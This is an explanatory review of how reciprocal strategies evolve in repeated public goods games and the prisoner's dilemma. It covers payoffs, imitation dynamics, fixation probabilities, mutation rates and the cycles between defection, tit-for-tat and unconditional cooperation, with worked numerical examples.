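# How Reciprocal Strategies Evolve in Public Goods Games

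## The public goods game and the strategies that compete in it

A public goods game models a group that can produce something valuable to all its members if enough of them contribute. Each member decides whether to contribute to a common pool, the pool grows, and everyone receives an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money. Evolutionary game theorists use it to study which behaviours spread in a population whose members copy whoever does well. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) point out in *The Dynamics of Public Goods* that foraging, hunting and common defence often have this structure. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) adds the example of national leaders repeatedly trying to agree on cuts in greenhouse gases.

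In climate talks the same parties meet repeatedly, and each can base its next contribution on what the others did last time. Strategies that do this are called reciprocal. Whether they can spread among free riders, how long they last and what replaces them depend on the payoffs of the underlying game.

### Payoffs in a single round

Take a group of n members. A contributor pays an amount c into the pool and a defector pays nothing. The pool then grows by a factor r and splits into n equal shares. If k members contribute, the payoffs are:

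- defector: rck/n
- contributor: rck/n − c

The game is a dilemma when 1 < r < n (*Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*). Each contribution of c then raises the group's total payoff by (r − 1)c, but the contributor loses money because they get back only rc/n, which is less than the c they paid in.

Suppose n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. One unit contributed to the pool becomes three, and each of the five members receives 0.6. The contributor loses 0.4, and the other four members gain a total of 2.4.

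| Contributors (k) | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |

Within any row, a defector earns 1 more than a contributor, because both receive the same share but only the contributor has paid. Switching changes k, so a member deciding whether to switch has to compare neighbouring rows. In a group of five contributors, a member who stops contributing earns 2.4 instead of 2. The gain of 0.4, or c(1 − r/n) in general, is the same however many others contribute, so defecting always earns more in a single round. If all five members defect, each earns 0 instead of the 2 they would have earned by all contributing.

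Hauert and colleagues describe a laboratory version in which six strangers each have ten dollars. The experimenter triples the money they put into a pool and divides it equally among all six. Players get back only fifty cents from each dollar they contribute, but if all six contribute everything, each goes home with thirty dollars.

### Why contribution dies out

When groups form at random from a very large population in which a fraction x of the players are contributors, a player meets (n − 1)x contributors on average. Each of them adds rc/n to the player's payoff, so a defector earns (n − 1)xrc/n on average. A contributor earns the same amount plus rc/n, the return on their own contribution, minus c. Defectors therefore again earn c(1 − r/n) more than contributors. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that contributors decline and eventually disappear whenever r is smaller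 than n.

The usual way to turn payoffs into change over time is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Hauert and colleagues justify the equation by a simple story about imitation: now and then a player looks at a randomly chosen role model and, if the role model earns more, adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. With contributors and defectors only, the equation becomes

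dx/dt = −c(1 − r/n) x(1 − x),

which is −0.4x(1 − x) in the worked example. The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of the two types, so no initial majority of contributors is large enough to hold. A population that starts with 90 per cent contributors is down to 10 per cent after about 11 units of time. The average payoff, (r − 1)cx, falls from 1.8 to 0.2 along the way. Every player who switches copies someone better off, and the population gets poorer as a result.

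Contributors are at a slightly greater disadvantage in a finite population because they cannot be their own co-players, so each has one fewer contributor to meet than a defector does. With Z = 100 players, the payoff gap in the example widens from 0.40 to about 0.42. Chance also affects copying in a finite population, so a strategy with a lower payoff can sometimes spread. In the one-shot game, contribution is still always less likely to spread than defection.

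### What repetition changes

After each round, the group plays again with probability w. Round t therefore takes place with probability w raised to the power t − 1, and summing over all rounds gives a mean of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A continuation probability of 0.5 gives two rounds on average, and the value Pinheiro and colleagues mostly use, 0.96, gives 25. Players never know whether a round is the last, so they can never be sure that the others will have no chance to respond to a defection.

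Repetition does not help players who contribute regardless of what happens, because they lose the same 0.4 in every round, but it matters once players respond to each other. If the other four members of the example group contribute in the first round and continue only as long as all five members do, a fifth player who always contributes earns 2 per round, or 2/(1 − w) over the whole game. A fifth player who never contributes earns 2.4 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Contributing is therefore the better choice if w exceeds 1/6. For other values of n and r, w must exceed (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* summarises the familiar version of this argument for pairs, in which cooperation can become the self-interested choice if another encounter is likely enough and both sides reciprocate.

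The example favours reciprocity, because the other four members all apply the same strict rule and only the newcomer could be the culprit. Ordinary groups are more complicated. In a pair, a player who stops contributing in response to a free rider hurts only that free rider. In a larger group, as Pinheiro and colleagues observe, it is hard to tell towards whom one should reciprocate. Suppose that one of the five members free rides and one of the four contributors stops contributing in response. Each of the other four members loses 0.6, so the free rider bears only a quarter of the damage and the three remaining contributors bear the rest. Those three also see the number of contributions fall from four to three. If they see only the number, they cannot distinguish retaliation from a second case of free riding, and they may stop as well. If the contributors instead keep contributing, the free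 rider gains 0.6 from each of them in every round.

Experiments suggest that pairs and groups do differ. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* reports that reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move, often produce high cooperation in two-person games, in contrast to many public goods experiments.

### The competing strategies

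A strategy in the repeated game is a complete rule for when to contribute. Two of these rules do not depend on what the other players do. Unconditional contributors (ALLC) contribute in every round, and unconditional defectors (ALLD) never contribute.

A threshold reciprocator contributes only if at least M members of the group contributed in the previous round. Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012) studied this kind of reciprocation towards whole groups, in which the decision to contribute depends on what the player considers a fair group outcome. Players with a higher M are more demanding. At M = 0 the rule is ALLC, and at M = n it requires that everyone contributed. The count includes the player's own contribution, so at M = 1 a player who has contributed once meets the condition alone and, barring mistakes, keeps contributing forever.

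Strategies need a separate instruction for the first round because there is no earlier round to respond to. In *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, threshold players contribute in the first round, and the examples below follow that convention. Pinheiro and colleagues treat the first move as part of the strategy. Each strategy in their model has one yes-or-no instruction for the first round and one for each possible number of contributors in the previous round, from 0 to n. This gives 2^(n+2) possible strategies, or 128 in a group of five. Threshold reciprocators are a small part of that set, which also includes All-or-None, a non-threshold strategy that responds to unanimity.

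Proportional tit-for-tat (pTFT) replaces the sharp threshold with a probability that rises with the number of contributors. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) define a pTFT player as one who contributes with probability j/(n − 1) if j of the other n − 1 members contributed in the previous round. In a group of five, the probability is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In a group of two, it can only be 0 or 1, so the rule is the same as ordinary tit-for-tat.

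Hilbe and colleagues show that in an infinitely repeated game a pTFT player always earns exactly the average payoff of the rest of the group, whatever strategies the others use. All members receive the same share of the pool, so their payoffs differ only by how often they contribute. Over a long game, a pTFT player contributes as often as the others do on average, so it earns their average payoff and cannot be exploited for long or earn more than that average.

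### Six rounds in a mixed group

The group in this example has one ALLC player, one ALLD player, two threshold reciprocators (M = 3 and M = 4) and one pTFT player, again with r = 3 and c = 1. Everyone except the ALLD player contributes in the first round. After that, the pTFT player's choices involve chance, so the table shows one possible sequence of play. "C" means contribute, "D" means defect, and the number in brackets is the probability that the pTFT player contributes in that round.

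| Round | ALLC | M = 3 | M = 4 | pTFT | ALLD | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C | D | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | C | C | C | D (0.75) | D | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | C | C | D | C (0.75) | D | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | C | C | D | D (0.5) | D | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | C | D | D | C (0.5) | D | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | C | D | D | D (0.25) | D | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Four members contributed in round 1, enough for both threshold players. The pTFT player saw three of the four others contribute, so it had a 75 per cent chance of contributing again, but it defected. That left three contributors in round 2, too few for the player with M = 4, who stopped contributing in round 3. The pTFT player defected again in round 4, leaving two contributors, and the player with M = 3 then stopped as well. Neither threshold player will contribute again, because only the ALLC and pTFT players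 are left to contribute and two contributions meet neither threshold. The ALLC player keeps contributing and takes a loss in round 6.

If the pTFT player had kept contributing, the number of contributors would have stayed at four. Neither threshold player would have responded to the free rider, who would have collected 2.4 in every round. A reciprocator with M = 5 would have stopped contributing at once, but that would have withheld its contribution from three contributors as well as the defector. A stricter threshold deprives free riders of their payoff but also makes it easier for cooperation in the group to collapse.

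Over the six rounds, the ALLD player earns 9, the player with M = 4 earns 7, the pTFT player 6, the player with M = 3 earns 5 and the ALLC player 3. The less often a player contributed, the more it earned. In a mixed group, then, reciprocators earn less than defectors but more than unconditional cooperators. But five threshold reciprocators grouped together would have earned 12 each over the same six rounds, more than the ALLD player earned in the mixed group, while five defectors would have earned nothing. How well reciprocators do in the whole population therefore depends on how often they are grouped with each other.

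### Direct reciprocity and its neighbours

All the reciprocal rules above use direct reciprocity, meaning that a player's choice depends on what the same partners or group did in earlier rounds. Conditional cooperation is broader. It covers anyone who contributes more when others do, or when they expect others to. The two terms often appear together in work on repeated games. For example, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) examines two-player strategies that respond to several past rounds, and the conditional behaviour there is direct reciprocity.

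One-shot games separate conditional cooperation from the reciprocity found in evolutionary models. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) sorted participants into dispositional conditional cooperators and free riders, then had them play a single public goods game. A conditional cooperator in that game has no earlier round to respond to and no later round to influence. In the group of five, someone who contributes because they expect the other four to do so gets 2 instead of the 2.4 they could get by contributing nothing. A reciprocator in an evolutionary model needs only a rule that responds to past play, with no taste for fairness or expectations about others. Evidence that people match others' contributions therefore does not by itself show that they follow a strategy favoured by repetition.

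Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, contrasts direct reciprocity with indirect reciprocity, which depends on a reputation or "image score". The "downstream reciprocators" in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026) use indirect reciprocity. They cooperate with anyone whose public image is good and defect against everyone else. To do this they need information about how a stranger has behaved elsewhere, while a threshold reciprocator needs only the number of contributions that its own group made in the last round.

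Finally, punishment lets a player respond to a defector without harming the rest of the group. In one case that Hauert and colleagues work through, a punisher gives up 1 to take 2 from a defector. Withholding a contribution in the group of five instead saves a player 0.4 in that round, but it takes 0.6 from every other member, whatever that member has done. Because punishers give up some of their own payoff, punishment also creates a second opportunity to free ride. A player who contributes and leaves the punishing to others is better off than one who does both.

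## How strategies are copied, tried out and lost in a finite population

In a finite population, a higher payoff makes a strategy more likely to spread but doesn't guarantee it. A lone defector among 99 contributors earns more than any of them, yet defection usually disappears before everyone has copied it. Calculating the probability that a strategy spreads requires specifying who copies whom and how reliably.

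### One step of the process

Hilbe and colleagues set out the steps for repeated public goods games. Groups of n players form at random from the population of Z, and each strategy's payoff is its average over all the groups it could land in. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation*, work out these averages for a single round. If j of the Z players contribute, the expected payoffs are:

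- ALLC: (rc/n)[1 + (j − 1)(n − 1)/(Z − 1)] − c
- ALLD: (rc/n) j(n − 1)/(Z − 1)

In the worked example (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1) with Z = 100, a lone defector among 99 contributors earns 2.4, and each contributor earns about 1.98. When only one contributor is left, it earns −0.4 and the defectors earn about 0.02. The gap of about 0.42 is the same at both ends and everywhere in between:

Δ = c − (rc/n)(Z − n)/(Z − 1) = 1 − 0.6 × 95/99 ≈ 0.424.

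Next, chance picks one player and one role model. The player adopts the model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(payoff of model − payoff of player))).

If both players earn the same, the probability of switching is one half. With β = 1, a contributor who compares payoffs with a defector switches with probability 0.60, and a defector who compares payoffs with a contributor switches with probability 0.40, so players copy worse strategies quite often. With probability μ, the player skips the comparison and adopts a random strategy.

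Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, named this rule pairwise comparison. They took the formula from statistical physics, where β corresponds to an inverse temperature. At β = 0 (infinite temperature), payoffs are irrelevant and a player copies the model with probability 1/2. In the limit of infinite β, players always copy a model who earns more and never copy one who earns less.

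The effect of a given β depends on the payoffs it multiplies, so it can differ between studies. According to *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, while multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. If a repeated game lasts 25 rounds on average and players compare their total payoffs, the gap between ALLD and ALLC is 25 times as large as in one round, so β = 1 has the same effect as β = 25 on payoffs per round. Traulsen and colleagues add up each player's payoffs against all 19 opponents in a population of 20, which puts defectors 21 points ahead in their Prisoner's Dilemma. A β of 0.01 there is about as strong as 0.5 in the public goods example. The calculations below use payoffs per round.

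Averaging over all possible groups also removes the effect of chance on payoffs. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, keep that effect by giving the player and the role model each a payoff from one randomly drawn group. Players then follow the imitation rule behind the replicator equation and copy only models who earned more. A contributor can still earn more than a defector. In the worked example, a contributor grouped with three other contributors earns 1.4, while a defector whose group has only one contributor earns 0.6.

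The Moran process, an older model from population genetics, uses births and deaths instead of copying. One individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness is a mixture of a baseline and the game payoff, 1 − β + β × payoff. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* shows that the two processes agree when β is small. At larger values, the Moran process depends on the payoffs themselves as well as the gap between them. With β = 0.5, the lone defector among contributors is 1.14 times as fit as they are, whereas defectors are 1.71 times as fit as the last remaining contributor, although the payoff gap is 0.424 in both cases. Fitness also has to stay positive, and the last contributor's payoff of −0.4 rules out any β above about 0.71. Pairwise comparison has no such limit, and it leads to a simpler formula for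 a strategy's chances.

### The chance that a single mutant takes over

Suppose that i players use a new strategy A and everyone else uses the resident strategy B. In one step without mutation, i can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. A rise and a fall both require that the player and the role model use different strategies, and chance is equally likely to pick them in either order. Only the copying probabilities differ. Dividing one by the other gives

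γᵢ = (chance that i falls)/(chance that i rises) = exp(−β(payoff of A − payoff of B)).

Now let φᵢ be the probability that A eventually takes over. After one step the number of A players is i − 1, i or i + 1, so φᵢ is the average of the three corresponding probabilities, weighted by how likely each move is. Rearranging that equation gives

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = γᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

Each extra A player thus adds γᵢ times as much to the chance of success as the one before. The first adds φ₁, since a strategy that nobody uses cannot take over. All Z increments together add up to 1, since a strategy that everybody uses has already done so. It follows that

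φ₁ = 1/(1 + Σ γ₁γ₂⋯γₖ), with k running from 1 to Z − 1.

This is the fixation probability. The formula also covers strategies whose advantage changes with their numbers, as a reciprocator's does. For ALLD and ALLC the payoff gap is constant, so every γ equals exp(−βΔ) when a defector invades, and the sum is a geometric series:

φ₁ = (1 − exp(−βΔ))/(1 − exp(−βΔZ)).

With β = 1, the numerator is 1 − 0.654 = 0.346 and the denominator is almost exactly 1. A single defector therefore has about a 35 per cent chance of converting the whole population. A neutral mutant, whose payoff equals everyone else's, has a chance of 1/Z, or 1 per cent.

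A lone defector is at risk almost entirely in the first few steps, when one or two unlucky comparisons can eliminate it. Two defectors take over with probability 0.57, five with 0.88 and ten with 0.99. For a contributor among defectors, the bias works against it at every step up to 100. The ratio of the contributor's fixation probability to the defector's is exp(−β(Z − 1)Δ), where (Z − 1)Δ is 42 with these parameters.

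| Selection strength β | Contributor copies a defector it looks at | One ALLD takes over ALLC | One ALLC takes over ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.042 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.346 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At β = 0.1, a contributor is only slightly more likely to copy a defector (0.51) than a defector is to copy a contributor (0.49), yet the defector is 67 times as likely to take over. A takeover requires many comparisons, so a slight bias in each adds up to a large bias in the outcome. Traulsen and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations of a population of 20, with 10,000 runs for each result, and the two agreed very closely.

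### When mutations are rare

A mutation starts each of these contests. If the contest ends before the next mutation, the population is uniform nearly all the time, and its history can be described as a sequence of uniform states, such as everyone playing ALLC and then everyone playing ALLD. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this description becomes exact as the mutation rate μ approaches zero.

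With K strategies, their method needs only a K × K matrix. The entry for a move from strategy A to strategy B is the probability that a B mutant appears in a population of A players, multiplied by the probability that this mutant takes over. The probability of staying at A is one minus the sum of the other entries in its row. The matrix defines a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time the population spends at each strategy. For small μ, the time spent in mixtures of two strategies is proportional to μ, and the time spent in mixtures of three or more is smaller still.

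When ALLC and ALLD are the only strategies and mutation is equally likely in both directions, the two fixation probabilities determine the share of time the population spends at each. The population spends 40 per cent of its time at ALLC when β = 0.01 and 1.5 per cent when β = 0.1. When β = 1 the share is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, so a population that has switched to defection will in practice never switch back. A reciprocal strategy adds a third state and another way out of defection.

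The shortcut became standard in research on direct reciprocity because it is many orders of magnitude faster than simulating every player (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, 2023). *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”* (McAvoy, 2015) extended the theorem to processes in which some states cannot be reached from others. Theorists still use the shortcut for public goods games, for instance in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026).

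In this limit, the result no longer depends on the overall mutation rate, but it still depends on the relative rates. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each of which does best against itself. In a population of ten with equal mutation rates, the second strategy holds the population 6 per cent of the time. If its players mutate a hundred times less often than the others, that share rises to 87 per cent, with no change in payoffs. In a population of 50, the same change leaves it below 1 per cent. Most models assume that all mutations are equally likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other plausible mutation patterns in models of reciprocity in pairs and of punishment in public goods games, and found less cooperation in both.

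The formulas for fixation times in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* show roughly how rare mutations must be. In the worked example with β = 1, a defector that takes over needs about 3,900 steps on average, or 39 per player. A successful neutral mutant needs about 19,800, close to 2Z², because selection does not speed its spread. With μ = 0.0001, two new mutations would arrive on average during that neutral takeover, so this rate is too high, consistent with the usual condition that μZ² should be well below 1.

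*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) derives a looser bound for most games, in which μ must be below 1/(Z ln Z), or about 0.002 for 100 players. This can be low enough because most mutants vanish quickly and leave the population uniform again. At that rate, though, about 40 more mutations would occur while a neutral mutant spread to fixation, and some could introduce defectors. In games where each strategy does better when it is rare, selection keeps the strategies mixed, so μ must be below exp(−Z)/√Z. With 100 players that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which makes the approximation useless for these games.

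### When players explore often

People may try out new behaviour much more often than these limits allow. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) studies this case using the same parameters as the worked example. It varies μ from 0.0001 to 1 and assumes perfect copying (infinite β). The game has a single round, so it contains no reciprocators. Some versions add punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.3 to take 1 from a defector, and some add loners, who stay out of the game for a fixed payoff.

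When players could only contribute or defect, defectors were the majority at every mutation rate μ below 1. Some contributors remain only because mutation sometimes makes players choose a strategy at random. In a large population, the balance between copying and mutation leaves about 11 per cent contributors at μ = 0.2 and 29 per cent at μ = 0.5.

Once punishers are added, the outcome depends on the mutation rate. When mutations are rare, punishment fails in the compulsory game. After defectors disappear, contributors who do not punish earn exactly as much as punishers and can replace them by neutral drift. The next defector then takes over with certainty, and no single contributor or punisher can invade afterwards. When mutations are frequent, all three types are always present, so this sequence does not occur and a chain over uniform populations cannot represent the dynamics. Punishers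 keep losing payoff by fining defectors, while ordinary contributors earn more than either because they neither punish nor get fined. At a mutation rate of μ = 0.5, the population settles near one mixture, in which ordinary contributors are the most common type. At around μ = 0.2, there are two stable mixtures, one dominated by contributors and one by defectors, and chance can move the population from one to the other.

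Loners make almost no difference at high mutation rates. When mutations are rare, they can displace defectors and then give way to punishers, who dominate the population 94 per cent of the time.

Traulsen and colleagues consider exploration rates above 10 per cent reasonable because roughly 20 per cent of players contribute in compulsory public goods experiments without punishment. This is weak evidence about exploration, because random trials alone would produce that share in their model only if μ were about 0.35, and players who contribute because they expect others to do so would produce the same share. Experiments are needed to test whether people copy and explore in this way at all.

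The best evidence on how frequent mutation affects reciprocity comes from games between pairs. Tkadlec and colleagues studied the donation game, in which a player incurs a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. One of their models has 100 players, a cost of 0.7, a benefit of 1 and three strategies: ALLD, ALLC and a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. At mutation rates below about 0.004, almost everyone defected almost all the time. At rates between roughly 0.025 and 0.06, players cooperated about 90 per cent of the time. Mutation kept introducing reciprocators into populations of defectors, which made it easier for reciprocators to become numerous enough to do better than defectors. It also kept a few defectors among the reciprocators. Those defectors exploit ALLC more than they exploit reciprocators, so ALLC earns less than reciprocity and cannot spread by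 drift.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that this second effect depends on population size. With 100 players, more mutation shortened the periods of cooperation. With 500 or 1,000 players, it lengthened them or left them about the same, until mutation overwhelmed selection. In a population of 1,000 under strong selection, cooperation prevailed nearly all the time for μ between 0.005 and 0.05, whereas defection was more common below 0.0001. The rare-mutation chain can therefore underestimate the success of reciprocity. How much it does so in larger groups is uncertain, because a reciprocator there cannot single out the defector it responds to.

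Mutation has a much less dramatic effect when players do not copy each other. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) solved a public goods game in which players compare their payoff with what they would have earned from the other action. As μ rises, the level of contribution changes linearly from the level that selection alone would produce to the level of random choice. With the switching formula used above and β = 1, players in the worked example contribute about 40 per cent of the time even without mutation. The slight preference for defection that drives contributors out of a copying population only makes each player here contribute somewhat less than half the time.

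### Chance in copying and chance in play

Imperfect copying alone cannot save contributors. In an infinite population the wrong choices average out, so at β = 1 contributors still inevitably decline, though about five times more slowly than under perfect copying. A strategy with a lower payoff can take over only if the population is also finite, because then a run of unlikely copies can reach the last player. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* repeatedly simulates the spread of a superior strategy that starts at 20 per cent of the population. The results soon diverge widely from run to run with 100 players, but stay close together with 10,000.

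Neutral drift also occurs in finite populations, even when players compare payoffs perfectly. When two strategies earn the same, players have no reason to prefer either, so the number using each changes by chance. Copying can eliminate a strategy but cannot introduce one, so a strategy that has died out returns only through mutation.

All of these events change which strategies players hold, whereas an execution error changes a single move. An ALLC player with ε = 0.01 defects by accident in one round out of a hundred, but its strategy is still ALLC, so an imitator copies ALLC. A player who mutates to ALLD keeps defecting until it switches again. Nowak's model has separate parameters for mutation and for noise in the moves.

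Execution errors thus influence evolution only through payoffs, and for unconditional strategies the influence is small. With ε = 0.01, ALLC players contribute in 99 per cent of rounds and ALLD players in 1 per cent, which shrinks the payoff gap between them by 2 per cent and lowers the defector's fixation probability from 0.346 to 0.340. Errors can lower reciprocators' payoffs more, because the other members of the group respond to the mistaken move and cannot tell that it was an accident.

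## How populations cycle between defection, reciprocity and unconditional contribution

A population that can choose only between ALLC and ALLD falls into defection and, under all but very weak selection, stays there. Adding a reciprocal strategy lets it escape, because reciprocators can replace defectors. Once the defectors have gone, however, unconditional contributors can replace the reciprocators, which allows defectors to return. The best-known analysis of this cycle concerns pairs of players, with tit-for-tat (TFT) as the reciprocal strategy.

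### Tit-for-tat in pairs

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modelled a finite population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player counterpart of the public goods game. Players always defect (ALLD), copy their partner's last move (TFT) or always cooperate (ALLC). More successful strategies tend to spread, and mutation occasionally turns a strategy into either of the others with equal probability. The model also slightly reduces TFT's payoff to account for its complexity. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that TFT players have to interpret their partner's last move before responding, whereas ALLC and ALLD players can ignore it.

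Toupo and colleagues use a standard set of payoffs that is convenient for seeing how the three strategies compare. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a game of ten rounds, before any complexity cost, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
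| ALLD earns | 1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| TFT earns | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| ALLC earns | 0 | 3 | 3 |

ALLD is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else plays ALLD, a player who switches to another strategy earns strictly less. A lone TFT player gets 0.9 instead of 1, because it cooperates once before it learns what its partner does. TFT is not a strict equilibrium, because an ALLC player in a population of TFT players earns the same 3 as everyone else, or slightly more with the complexity cost. Imhof and colleagues note that ALLD is the only strict equilibrium of the three, so the classical theory of very large populations would select it.

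The finite populations cycled repeatedly from always defecting (ALLD) to tit-for-tat (TFT), then to always cooperating (ALLC) and back to ALLD. The time average of these cycles could be concentrated entirely on TFT.

The two findings are compatible because strictness means only that a single deviator does worse, and a finite population can overcome that disadvantage by chance. If a few TFT players survive long enough to meet each other, they earn 3 in those games, which soon makes up for what they lose to defectors. The share of time the population spends at each strategy then depends on how quickly it leaves that strategy. Defectors replace ALLC almost at once. TFT resists defectors and disappears only when ALLC spreads through it, which is slow if the two earn the same or nearly the same.

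### When the time average settles on tit-for-tat

Imhof and colleagues stated part of this result without a proof. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) supplied the mathematics for a broad class of copying processes, including pairwise comparison and the Moran process. In the limit of rare mutation, what happens as the population grows depends on how many rounds the players play.

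If the number of rounds is finite, ALLD wins in the limit of large populations. TFT players earn more than defectors only once they reach a certain share of the population, about 6 per cent in a ten-round game. As the table shows, that takes eight TFT players in a population of 100 and 590 in a population of 10,000. A single mutant will hardly ever give rise to 590 TFT players by chance. The probability that TFT reaches the required share falls exponentially with population size Z, whereas the probability that ALLC replaces TFT by drift falls only as 1/Z. A large enough population is therefore far more likely to move away from TFT than to return to it.

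More rounds lower the barrier. With 100 rounds instead of ten, 52 TFT players are enough to overcome it in the population of 10,000. If the game never ends, the first-round loss no longer affects the average payoff, so the barrier disappears. ALLD is then no longer a strict Nash equilibrium, and large populations play the reciprocal strategies nearly all the time.

Real games end, so the most useful result is Fudenberg and Imhof's proof that reciprocators also prevail in finitely repeated games, provided that the population is neither too small nor too large and there are enough rounds. A very small population drifts from TFT to ALLC too often. In a very large one, the barrier to TFT's spread is too high. The range of population sizes that works can be arbitrarily wide, but a wider range requires more rounds.

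Their model has no complexity cost and includes a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. When this strategy can resist defectors, the population plays TFT two thirds of the time and win-stay, lose-shift the remaining third. A population of TFT players can drift to win-stay, lose-shift or to ALLC. If it drifts to ALLC, defectors take over and TFT soon replaces them. A population of win-stay, lose-shift players can drift to TFT directly or reach it through ALLC and defection. Two routes therefore lead from win-stay, lose-shift to TFT and only one leads back, which produces the two-to-one ratio. If defectors can invade win-stay, lose-shift, the population plays TFT nearly all the time.

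These results all assume that players carry out their strategies without error. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* examines the same cycle in a population of 100 whose players make mistakes. A single TFT player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant. Once TFT has taken over, errors give ALLC an advantage, because it avoids the series of retaliations that one mistake can start between two TFT players.

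### The same strategies without chance

In an infinite population, luck averages out and a strategy cannot cross a barrier by accident. Toupo and colleagues studied this case with the replicator equation and endless rounds. Write d and a for the shares of ALLD and ALLC in the population, and κ for the complexity cost of TFT per round. With the payoffs above, the strategies earn on average:

- ALLD: 1 + 4a
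- TFT: 3 − 2d − κ
- ALLC: 3 − 3d

The cycle follows from these three lines. TFT earns more than ALLC when d is greater than κ, which with κ = 0.1 means when more than 10 per cent of the population defects. When defectors are rarer than that, vigilance lowers TFT players' payoffs by more than it saves them, and ALLC gains on TFT. Defectors benefit only from ALLC, and when they are very rare, they earn more than TFT once ALLC makes up more than 47.5 per cent of the population. They then spread at ALLC's expense. After ALLC has gone, TFT can grow again only if it still makes up more than κ/2, or 5 per cent, of the population.

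Without mutation, the cycle stops at that last step. If TFT costs nothing, defectors die out from almost every starting mixture, leaving some mixture of TFT and ALLC. Toupo and colleagues found that defectors eventually take over for good if TFT has any positive cost. Lasting oscillations cannot keep TFT in the population, because a general theorem rules out limit cycles in every replicator equation with three strategies. A limit cycle is a repeating oscillation that the population returns to after a small disturbance.

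Mutation removes that restriction. Imhof and colleagues had already found limit cycles in their infinite-population equations when every strategy could mutate into every other. To find out how much of that mutation was necessary, Toupo and colleagues allowed only one of the six possible mutations at a time, for example from TFT to ALLC but not back. Each of the six produced stable limit cycles for some combinations of mutation rate and complexity cost. The cycles always ran from near ALLD towards TFT, then ALLC, then back towards ALLD.

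When TFT mutates to ALLC, cooperation survives only at some combinations of cost and mutation rate. If TFT is too costly or mutation too frequent, defectors eliminate everyone else. At a suitable mutation rate, a lower cost produces a limit cycle, and an even lower cost shrinks the cycle to a steady mixture of all three strategies. The mutation rate cannot be too low either, since defectors take over when there is a cost but no mutation. Full defection is stable even where the cycle or the steady mixture exists, so the starting point decides whether the population keeps cooperating or ends up at ALLD. The finite population studied by Imhof and colleagues did not depend on its starting point in this way, because mutation and chance eventually move it out of any state.

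Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) also looked for a steady mixture, in larger groups. In *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, they asked whether the three types of player they had seen in an experiment could persist together under the replicator equation. Their cooperators usually contribute and their defectors usually defect. The third type, "moody" conditional cooperators, respond to their own last move as well as the others' last moves. After defecting, they cooperate with a fixed low probability. After cooperating, they cooperate again with a probability that rises with the share of the others who cooperated.

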